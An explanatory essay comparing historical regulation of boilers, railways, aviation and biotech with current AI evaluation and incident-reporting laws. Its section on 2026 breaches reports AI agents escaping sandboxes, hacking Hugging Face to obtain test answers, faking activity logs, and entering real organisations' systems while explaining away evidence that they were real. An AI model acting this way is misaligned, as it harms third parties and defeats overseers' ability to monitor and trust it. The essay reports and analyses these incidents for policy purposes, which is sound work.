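# How regulators formed workable rules for technologies they did not yet understand

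## The problem of making rules before the technology is understood

Governments have regulated dangerous technologies since the early age of steam, often starting before engineers or scientists agreed on what the danger was. After a run of accidents, or out of fear of one, a legislature instructs an agency, a group of inspectors or a profession to make the technology safe. That body then has to turn the instruction into requirements that a boiler maker, an airline or a laboratory can follow. Steamboats, railways, aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines, embryo research and genetic engineering all passed through this stage, and people who propose rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now cite several of them as precedents.

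In 1838 the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required inspectors to certify whether a steamboat's boilers were "sound and fit for use". The act specified no test and no pressure, so the certificate recorded an inspector's opinion. In 1852 Congress amended the law to require inspectors to test each boiler with water pressure every year. The amended law set 110 pounds per square inch as the highest working pressure for a standard new high-pressure boiler, which first had to withstand 165 pounds in the test.

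### Mandates and workable rules

A mandate is the instruction in a law or resolution that tells a body what to achieve, often in general words such as "suitable" or "adequate". "Sound and fit for use" is a mandate. A workable rule has to pass four tests:

- it tells a regulated party what to do;
- an outsider can check whether the party has done it;
- it bears on the real cause of harm;
- the responsible body can change it.

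The 1852 pressure requirement did well on the first two tests. An owner knew what pressure the boiler had to withstand, and two inspectors with a pump and a gauge could expect to agree on the result. The third test was harder because it depended on why boilers burst. A boiler that held cold water at 165 pounds per square inch in the spring could still fail in the summer if the crew let the water run low over a hot fire. The requirement was weak on the fourth test because the statute set the figure of 110 pounds, and changing it took another act of Congress.

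However, a general word like "suitable" can outlast several generations of equipment, while a number may be out of date within a few years. The 1852 act set figures but also required "suitable" hoses, safety valves and gauges, and in places it let inspectors depart from the figures if they could do so safely. Most of the statutes in the later cases also combine numbers with general words, and the practical question is who decides what the general words require, and on what evidence.

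### Three kinds of rule

Rules also differ in how much the regulator has to know before writing them. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study of high-hazard industries, sorts safety rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one component of a problem or the whole problem.

A prescriptive rule names the device, material or step that a firm must use. The 1838 steamboat act, for example, required vessels to steer with iron rods or chains instead of ropes. Whoever writes such a rule must already know the hazard (here, rope that burns or breaks) and a remedy that works.

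A performance rule sets the result and leaves the means open. The regulator does not have to choose a design, but does need a result that someone can measure and that is a reasonable proxy for safety. The 1852 act, for example, required a lifeboat able to sustain fifty people, including those clinging to its sides. Pure performance rules are rare, and the same clause also prescribed that the boat be made of metal.

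A management-based rule requires a firm to write, follow and show its own safety plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies this approach in food safety, among other fields. A food processor under such a rule works out where contamination could enter its production line, sets a limit at each of those points and keeps records for the inspector. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) warns that people sometimes mislabel these rules "performance-based". The distinction matters because a firm can comply fully with a planning requirement without reaching any particular level of safety.

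Management-based rules are attractive for a new technology because, as the National Academies observe, the sources of risk may be complex and unknown to the regulator, in which case the firm is better placed to look for them. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI, describing fixed regulatory barriers as unrealistic and recommending a management-based approach. Under such rules, an inspector can confirm that a plan exists and that staff follow it, but judging whether the plan is any good takes much of the knowledge that the regulator lacked. Perhaps for that reason, regulators tend to combine management-based rules with specific rules about known hazards.

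The National Academies' scheme allows for a fourth design, the general duty. Coglianese gives the example of an order to keep a workplace free from recognized hazards. A general duty passes the mandate on to the firm largely unchanged and leaves a court or an inspector to decide afterwards whether the firm met it. The 1838 act similarly made a burst boiler evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

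### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. Collingridge held that one or both conditions are often missing. He wrote that early on, when a technology can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

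Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the problems of leaded petrol or urban air pollution. Decades later the harms were easy to list, but by then many other technologies depended on the car and would have had to change with it.

Collingridge had little hope that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he looked for ways to keep technology controllable. He argued that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this was one of several strategies. Another was to keep options open, for instance by building a system from many small units instead of a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

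Croy's main objection is that a developer cannot tell how much to spend on correctability without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. Correctability requires monitoring and slower or less efficient designs, which someone must pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy concludes that Collingridge needed the predictions that his own argument had ruled out. In Croy's view, ignorance is better understood as a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its likely effects were far easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908.

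The historical record favours Croy's version over the stark one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, sets the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the extreme claim, that adequate control is impossible, is false. Three sorts of case went comparatively well:

- A new technology may do harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine still emits pollutants whose chemistry regulators know.
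- Designers may be able to build precaution into a small number of facilities run by competent operators. Nuclear power, which Collingridge thought the clearest instance of the dilemma, belongs here: the article puts projected public deaths from the worst US commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, at zero.
- The risk may arise in research, before anyone has deployed a product.

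Technologies were harder to control when the causal mechanism was new, when the harm depended on how people and institutions responded, or when the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI has all three features, at least to some degree, which is a reason for caution in applying lessons from boilers and reactors to it. According to the article, even in the successful cases regulators commonly let a harmful activity grow before bringing it under control, and this worked only where the damage was not sudden or irreversible.

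A regulator that waits for better knowledge may also face pressure in the meantime to assume that the risk is small. The same article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear. Those who profit from fishing press for an optimistic estimate and tend to get it.

A rule that is easy to revise partly answers the dilemma, which is why the fourth test of workability matters. But it is a weaker remedy than Collingridge's own, because an agency can rewrite a regulation in a month and still face a fleet, a power station or an industry that would take twenty years to alter.

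### The cases

In most of the main cases, listed in the table, a legislature gave the mandate to regulate. The exception is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, where researchers introduced the first restraint. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* traces the events from their open letter, through a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, to official guidelines in June 1976.

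| Case | Body in charge | Words of the mandate | Early concrete rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US, 1838–1852 | Inspectors whom district judges appointed; from 1852, inspectors with Treasury approval | Boilers "sound and fit for use" (1838) | Annual water-pressure test; 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler (1852) |
| Railways, Britain, 1840–1889 | Board of Trade and its inspectors | Power to delay a new line whose opening would mean "danger to the public" (1842) | Compulsory accident reports (1840); block signalling and continuous brakes for passenger trains (1889) |
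| Civil aviation, US, from 1926 | Department of Commerce | Rate aircraft "as to their airworthiness" (1926) | Licences for aircraft and pilots (regulations of 1926) |
| Medicines, US, 1938–1970 | Food and Drug Administration | Drugs "safe for use" (1938); "substantial evidence" that they work (1962) | Regulation describing an adequate, well-controlled trial (1970) |
| Nuclear reactors, US, 1954–1962 | Atomic Energy Commission | "Adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" (1954) | Site criteria with numerical radiation doses (1962) |
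| Recombinant DNA, US, 1974–1976 | Researchers, then the National Institutes of Health | No statute; a letter from scientists calling for a voluntary halt to some experiments (1974) | Guidelines for research with the institutes' funding (1976) |
| Embryo research, UK, 1982–1990 | Warnock Committee, then the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | Advise on "policies and safeguards" (1982) | Fourteen-day limit on keeping or using an embryo (1990) |

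The time from mandate to concrete rule varies considerably. Congress took fourteen years to write concrete rules for boilers, while the biologists had guidelines about two years after their letter. A rule written quickly is not necessarily good, because it can be precise about the wrong thing.

### What a comparison of cases can show

Readers cannot infer how often early regulation succeeds by counting the successes in the table, because these are famous cases and not a random sample. People remember technologies that killed many passengers or prompted a celebrated meeting, but forget those that turned out harmless and those that early restrictions stopped before anyone learned whether the fear was justified.

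Researchers who study precedents for AI face the same selection problem. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them, and partly because they differ from one another. None was a perfect analogue, but Vermeer suggested when some of them might apply. Nuclear controls may be a useful model if dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. Genetic engineering is closer if dangerous AI is widely accessible, and the light governance of the internet may be enough for AI that poses minimal risk. Vermeer gives good reasons for these pairings, but they depend on facts about future AI that were unsettled when the study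 appeared.

*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, reaches a similar conclusion after looking at British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It found that these areas "do not map neatly onto AI regulation". It also noted that existing British regimes grew up over time in response to harm. Davies and Smakman take this as encouragement to set up a regulator early and improve it later, but it also means there are few examples of a regime that was in place before the harm.

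The nuclear precedent has attracted the most study. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on it and reported two basic limits that their writers acknowledge. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without a given treaty to see what difference it made. There was also only one nuclear age, and the record of it may be biased. The effects of domestic safety rules are just as hard to isolate. If boiler explosions became rarer after 1852, better iron and better-trained engineers could account for some of the change.

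Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because much of its value does not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history has given researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, and has made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides useful warnings where the analogy fails. For example, researchers can learn that a nuclear inspection method would not work for software, because software is much harder to detect and count than uranium.

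That standard seems right for the cases here. A single well-documented case can show that a mechanism is possible, or how one failed in detail, but not how likely the mechanism is to work again. Popular accounts of a case also need checking. Asilomar is famous as an example of scientists governing themselves, but Issues in Science and Technology describes it as a small part of a longer negotiation that included city councils and local residents.

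### Who oversees frontier AI in late 2026

No single body oversees frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their time. In the European Union, the Commission enforces the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, although members of Congress have proposed several. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, and Davies and Smakman argued in 2024 that it needed a statutory basis. Companies still make most decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release.

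## Experiments to find out what causes the harm

In 1830 nobody could say with confidence why steam boilers burst. Engineers knew from experience that explosions tended to follow low water, but they disagreed about the reason, and each explanation implied a different safety rule. If hydrogen was exploding inside the boiler, for example, a limit on steam pressure would do little good.

### How the Treasury came to pay for research

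On 24 February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up as the boat prepared to leave Memphis. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives a death toll of about 60, while *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives 40. The House of Representatives instructed the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate boiler accidents.

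Ingham began by asking questions, and hired two investigators, one for the Atlantic coast and one for the Mississippi valley. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help and insisted that explosions were none of the government's business, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1831 a customs surveyor in New York harbour tried repeatedly to visit one steamboat and always found the captain absent or indisposed. Many of the written replies the Treasury received were incomplete.

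The Franklin Institute of Philadelphia, a society of manufacturers, mechanics and scientists, had meanwhile started its own inquiry. In 1827 it had offered a silver medal for a way of making boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. Its members had run large experiments before. Morris (1987), in *The Franklin Institute and the Making of Industrial America*, describes the elaborate rig they built to measure the power of water wheels. But they had paid for that work with donations and doubted that they could raise more money so soon. The boiler committee therefore planned only to send out questionnaires and look for patterns in the answers.

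In late August 1830 Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy and chemistry, drew up a list of experiments that he expected to cost about $1,500, and Ingham told him to go ahead. Langlois and colleagues, following the historian A. Hunter Dupree, count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

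### What the experimenters found

The committee wanted to establish some causes of explosions and also "what are certainly not causes". Popular explanations included hydrogen, sudden flashes of steam, lightning, low water and badly made boilers.

Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder, fourteen inches long with brass ends, so the experimenters could watch the water boil. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and gauges. The group also blew up test boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. A second group, led by the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of boiler metals at high temperatures.

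According to the hydrogen theory, hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Some witnesses had reported a blue flame just before a boiler burst. The experimenters found that water did not decompose in this way inside a boiler. Even if it had, the hot iron would have absorbed oxygen, leaving too little for an explosive mixture.

When the water in a boiler ran low, the steam and the exposed metal became very hot, and engineers routinely pumped in cold water. Supporters of the flash-steam theory thought that this water turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure. To test this, the experimenters injected water into a boiler full of hot, unsaturated steam, meaning steam hot enough to evaporate more water. The pressure fell, and it fell further when they injected more water. Evidently, cooling the steam lowered the pressure more than the added steam raised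 it.

This result refuted the theory for hot steam, but did not rule out the danger of water meeting a large mass of red-hot iron. Johnson had in mind a boat that tipped when its passengers crowded to one side. Water would drain out of the boilers on the high side, the bare metal would overheat, and the water would rush back when the boat righted itself. He plunged heated iron into water and measured how much steam came off. Bernhardt reports Johnson's calculation that nine pounds of red-hot iron would add one pound of steam, and that the pressure in a typical boiler could reach 906 pounds per square inch. That was more than eight times the limit Congress set in 1852, though no one had measured such a pressure in a working boiler.

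In the quarry, the experimenters raised the pressure in a boiler gradually and it exploded, although many western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. They also found that a boiler could burst with plenty of water in it. These were probably the most useful results for someone writing rules. If a gradual rise in pressure can burst a boiler, then a pressure limit, a strength test and a working safety valve all address a real cause of explosions.

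Low water was also dangerous, because repeated heating and cooling weakened any metal the water did not cover. This was a more ordinary cause than those the popular theories proposed.

The group also tested a safety device that French law already required, a plate of metal alloy meant to melt at a set temperature and let the steam out. Bache found that some plates held until well after they should have given way. Steam pressure squeezed out the parts of the alloy that melted first, and the stiffer remainder blocked the hole. The remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure. The inventor Cadwallader Evans used this arrangement in his safety guard.

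Bernhardt argues that almost the whole programme was a search for such a heat-sensing device, because Bache distrusted the ordinary safety valve, which responds to pressure. The Institute never said so in print; Bernhardt infers it from the choice of experiments and later government letters. Work on the alloys did take up nearly a fifth of the committee's effort, but the quarry explosions and strength tests were useful whatever device a boat carried.

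### From the report to the engine room

The Franklin Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on boiler materials in 1837. It gave legislators definite proposals for inspections and certificates, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. But Congress did not pass a law until after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people. The new law gave inspectors no test to apply.

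The findings took longer still to reach the men who ran the boilers. Langlois and colleagues say that 500 copies of the report were printed, in addition to a serial version in the Institute's journal, and that few people on the rivers knew of it. The report was also hard to read. Engineers in Cincinnati told Congress in 1843 that scientific books on steam were written in "such unintelligible language" that a reader needed more than an ordinary education to follow them. These engineers held lectures in their workshops and asked the government to fund their own experiments, so they were not hostile to science.

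The Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, made another study of boiler explosions. His report, dated 30 December 1848 and issued in 1849, contained long abstracts of the Institute's work, which was by then more than ten years old. The government printed 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues say 1849 was arguably a turning point in popular understanding of boilers and why they exploded.

Bernhardt is more doubtful and argues that most engineers still could not understand the findings. Some did not want to try. In December 1850 a boy on the steamboat *Knoxville* offered the engineer a pamphlet about explosions. The engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books, and the boat blew up at New Orleans the same day. The story comes from Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a nearby boat, who had a motive to make it persuasive because he was urging Congress to require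 a safety guard invented by the pamphlet's author.

It is hard to tell how much the research improved safety. Langlois and colleagues suggest that it may have done more than federal regulation did, but their statistics do not test this directly. They found a long decline in explosions per mile travelled, with a further drop after the 1852 law. As a check on that result, they also looked for a drop beginning in 1850, just after the Patent Office report came out, but found no statistically significant one. Knowledge may have spread too gradually to cause a sudden change. In that case, its effect is part of the long decline and can't be separated from the effects of better gauges, better ironwork and more careful owners.

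The experiments took about six years and answered several of the questions Ingham had paid to investigate. The answers took another thirteen years to circulate widely, and many readers could not use them, so printing more copies solved only part of the problem. An engineer needed to know what to do when the water ran low, and he could not work that out from a laboratory report on the properties of steam.

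Boat owners could install safer equipment without taking a view on the theory of steam. Early feed pumps ran off the boat's main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. At a landing, the fires kept burning while the water in the boiler fell, and most explosions happened at or near docks. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump, known as the "doctor", which kept supplying water while the boat stood still.

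### Testing what AI models can do

The nearest counterpart in AI is capability evaluation, or testing what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. In November 2023, Britain set up a government body for this work, now called the AI Security Institute. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It took its present name in 2025.

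Both bodies test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. In a typical cyber test, evaluators give the model access to a computer system with a known weakness and see whether it can break in. In biology, they may ask the model expert-level questions, or compare how far novices get in a task with and without its help. The British institute also tests how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, and studies whether models could escape human control.

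Evaluators generally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. That is a much better reception than Ingham's investigators had, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also limit it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, evaluators can test it without permission. In 2025 CAISI downloaded models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers.

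Evaluators are fairly open about the limits of these tests. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed for a more skilful user with better tools, so a test can easily understate what a model can do. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources and were not judging whether the model was safe. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In December 2026 the British institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

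Bache's group at the Franklin Institute wanted to know why boilers burst. Even a perfect test of an AI model's capabilities would not give that kind of explanation for harm. An evaluator who finds that a model can break into a computer has measured a dangerous ability, but has not explained what would lead the model to use it without permission, or how much damage would follow if a criminal used it.

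Evaluators can reach the people who need their results more easily than the Institute could. A few companies build most frontier models, and an evaluator can tell them about a weakness before release. The Institute had to reach engineers scattered along thousands of miles of river.

But AI evaluators have far less time before their findings go out of date. The western steamboat engine had settled into its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so findings from 1836 still applied to the boats of 1849. AI developers replace their models within months, and the evaluator METR has found that the length of the tasks models can complete is growing rapidly. A careful test of a 2024 model is of little use for judging one released in 2026.

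## Learning from accidents and compulsory reports

A regulator that cannot run experiments can still study failures, as Britain's railway inspectors did for half a century. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, began inspecting railways in 1840 with a few army engineers, who had very little power over the companies they visited.

### Railway inspectors without the power to compel

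The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* let the Board demand returns from every company, including a list of accidents that had injured someone. From 1842 companies had forty-eight hours to report any accident that seriously injured a member of the public using the line. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1871* extended reporting to any death or injury, including those of staff, and to any collision or derailment involving a passenger train. The Board could add other kinds of accident that were likely to injure people. Companies therefore had to report passenger train derailments that hurt nobody, which might have the same causes as fatal ones.

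The LMS Society, a railway history group, dates the first inquiry to August 1840, after an iron casting fell from a train at Howden on the Hull and Selby Railway and derailed the carriages behind it. The Board could not yet order an inquiry, so its inspectors depended on the company's cooperation. An inspector would visit the site, examine the track and vehicles, question the staff, and write a report giving the cause and recommending changes. An act of 1871 allowed inspectors to enter railway premises and summon employees to answer questions, but barred them from "interference in the affairs of any company".

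The Board sent each report to the company and published it. The National Archives holds copies from 1840 to 1964 in its *Railway Inspectorate* series. Much of the pressure on companies to follow the recommendations came from publication. Newspapers reprinted the reports, and a company that ignored a warning and then had the same accident could expect hard questions from a coroner and injured passengers' lawyers. After 1871 the Board could also lend a coroner an expert assessor, whose report became public.

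By the 1870s the inspectors were repeatedly recommending the same three things. The first was interlocking, which mechanically prevents a signalman from setting signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) in conflict. The second was the block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of line. The third was a continuous brake, which works on every carriage, not just the engine and the guard's van. Parliament still did not make companies install them, but acts of 1873 and 1878 required companies to report how far they had adopted them, so that anyone could compare one railway with another.

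The companies objected to the cost and argued that drivers who relied on safety devices would pay less attention. The Board was also reluctant because a company could blame it if a device it had ordered failed. Waiting had some technical merit in the 1870s, when several brake designs were competing and an early rule might have required a poor one. By the late 1880s most large English companies had adopted the block system and continuous brakes on most of their passenger lines, but some smaller and poorer companies had not.

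On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew decided to divide the train and take the front part on first. The train's continuous brake could hold the carriages only while they were connected to the engine, so uncoupling released it. Only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held the ten carriages left on the hill. They rolled backwards and hit the next train, which staff had sent out after a fixed interval without knowing whether the line was clear. About 80 people died, many of them children.

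Parliament passed an act in under three months. It empowered the Board to order companies to adopt the block system and interlocking, and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that applied themselves if the train came apart. The block system would have kept the second train off the hill, and a self-applying brake would probably have held the carriages. Legislators could move this fast because the inspectors had already described the remedies in detail and the larger companies had shown that they worked. Those companies also had little left to lose from compulsion. Persuasion had worked reasonably well on companies that could afford the equipment, but it had not yet worked on the company carrying the passengers at Armagh.

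### Aviation reports that bypass the regulator

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

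The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but received few reports. Pilots and controllers were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which had a long record of aviation research and no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976, largely with FAA money.

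Reporters get two protections. NASA keeps their names from the FAA, whose own regulations forbid it to use the reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. There is also a limited immunity from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days;
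- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which has probably done more for the system than appeals to public spirit.

Analysts with aviation experience check each incoming report for urgent hazards. They may telephone the reporter for details, and they can send an alert to the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. They then return the part of the form showing the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the rest. The cleaned reports can go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter. NASA has received more than two million reports. They are useful for finding hazards but not for measuring how common they are, because reporting is voluntary and some people are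 much more likely to report than others.

The railway system legally required companies to report accidents and named them in public, while the aviation system invites individuals to report and hides who they are. This difference makes sense because a company could hardly conceal a train wreck, so a legal duty to report it was enforceable. Often only the crew knows about a misheard instruction, so a legal duty to report it would be easy to evade. Neither the early railway inspectors nor NASA could order a remedy, so action depended on the companies for railways and mainly on the FAA for aviation.

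### What AI developers must report

Most AI incidents are closer to the misheard instruction, since the evidence sits in a developer's own logs. But the AI laws follow the railway model and put a duty on the company. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
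- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

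The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies this list. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so developers of smaller models have no duty to report, whatever those models do. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's new oversight office may add reporting requirements by regulation.

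The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents. The act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. Two bills in Congress have not become law. The AI Incident Reporting Act would create a federal reporting duty, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The other bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

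| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
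| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill, June 2026) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, above thresholds the Commerce Department would set | 7 days from discovery | Secretary of Commerce |

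### The 2026 breaches

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. They reached 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion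 itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its models.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Meta also disclosed a breach during testing, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered companies' systems.

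At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under state law (Mission Local, 2026). Nobody had died or been injured, so only the law's deception trigger could apply. The law excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, contrary to KQED's account. Arnold and Llerena thought deception arguable and considered the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. In late August, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but the question of catastrophic risk remains open.

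The Anthropic cases fit the California definition less well, because the company found no attempt to conceal anything and no physical injury. Mission Local says that SB 53 did not cover these cases, the Meta case, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Under New York's law, which was not yet in force, the outcomes would have been the same, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

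The European duty is harder to apply, because a few stolen credentials may not amount to serious harm to property. The code of practice fits better, because its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta has not. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. At least one of the models in the OpenAI case was unreleased, and Anthropic had no plans for a general release of one of its three models. The House bill's wording would probably cover all of these breaches if the Commerce Department set the thresholds low enough.

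A reporting rule modelled on the 1871 railway act would be simpler. The act required companies to report any collision involving a passenger train. A developer would similarly have to report any case in which its model entered an outside system without permission. This rule would cover every breach described here, and nobody would first have to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

A reporting trigger doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic's later assessment (2026) disclosed a fourth breach, from January, that the July search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The California deadline and the proposed federal one run from discovery, so a developer that searches its logs carelessly has less to report. By contrast, the British government learned of another breach by Mythos 5 without a reporting law. Its own AI Security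 Institute was running the test and had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

Early reports can also get the cause wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still took harmful actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away inconvenient evidence. A report filed within 72 hours would have contained the earlier explanation. California and New York allow developers to amend their reports but do not require them to.

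AI investigators can replay an incident, which railway inspectors could not do, but their access is worse. An inspector after 1871 could summon a company's employees, whereas METR and Redwood could investigate OpenAI only on terms the company accepted. Those terms limited them to 18 days of activity and ruled out judging how well OpenAI had handled the problem. The initial report that California requires is also thin, covering only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

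Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest letting developers file anonymous, aggregated reports, much as NASA does for pilots. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI. Any given report to NASA could have come from hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models, and the details that make a report useful would often identify the sender. Despite the risk of exposure, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Compulsory reporting would at least put its competitors under the same scrutiny.

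## Inspectors and what they were told to check

Britain's railway inspectors could criticise a company's line in operation but could not order changes to it. American steamboat inspectors had more formal power. From 1838 a boat needed their certificate to get a licence, and an owner who ran a boat without one owed the government $500. But the certificates did little good for fourteen years, largely because of how Congress had set up the inspector's job.

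### Who appointed and paid the inspectors

Under the 1838 U.S. law, an owner who wanted an inspection applied to the federal district judge, who appointed one or more "skilled and competent" people. The owner paid each $5 per inspection. Langlois and colleagues say these fees were an inspector's only income, so one who often refused certificates could expect less work. They describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Nobody supervised the inspectors. A bill in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln would have required "two good and disinterested witnesses" at every inspection, which suggests some legislators knew about the problem.

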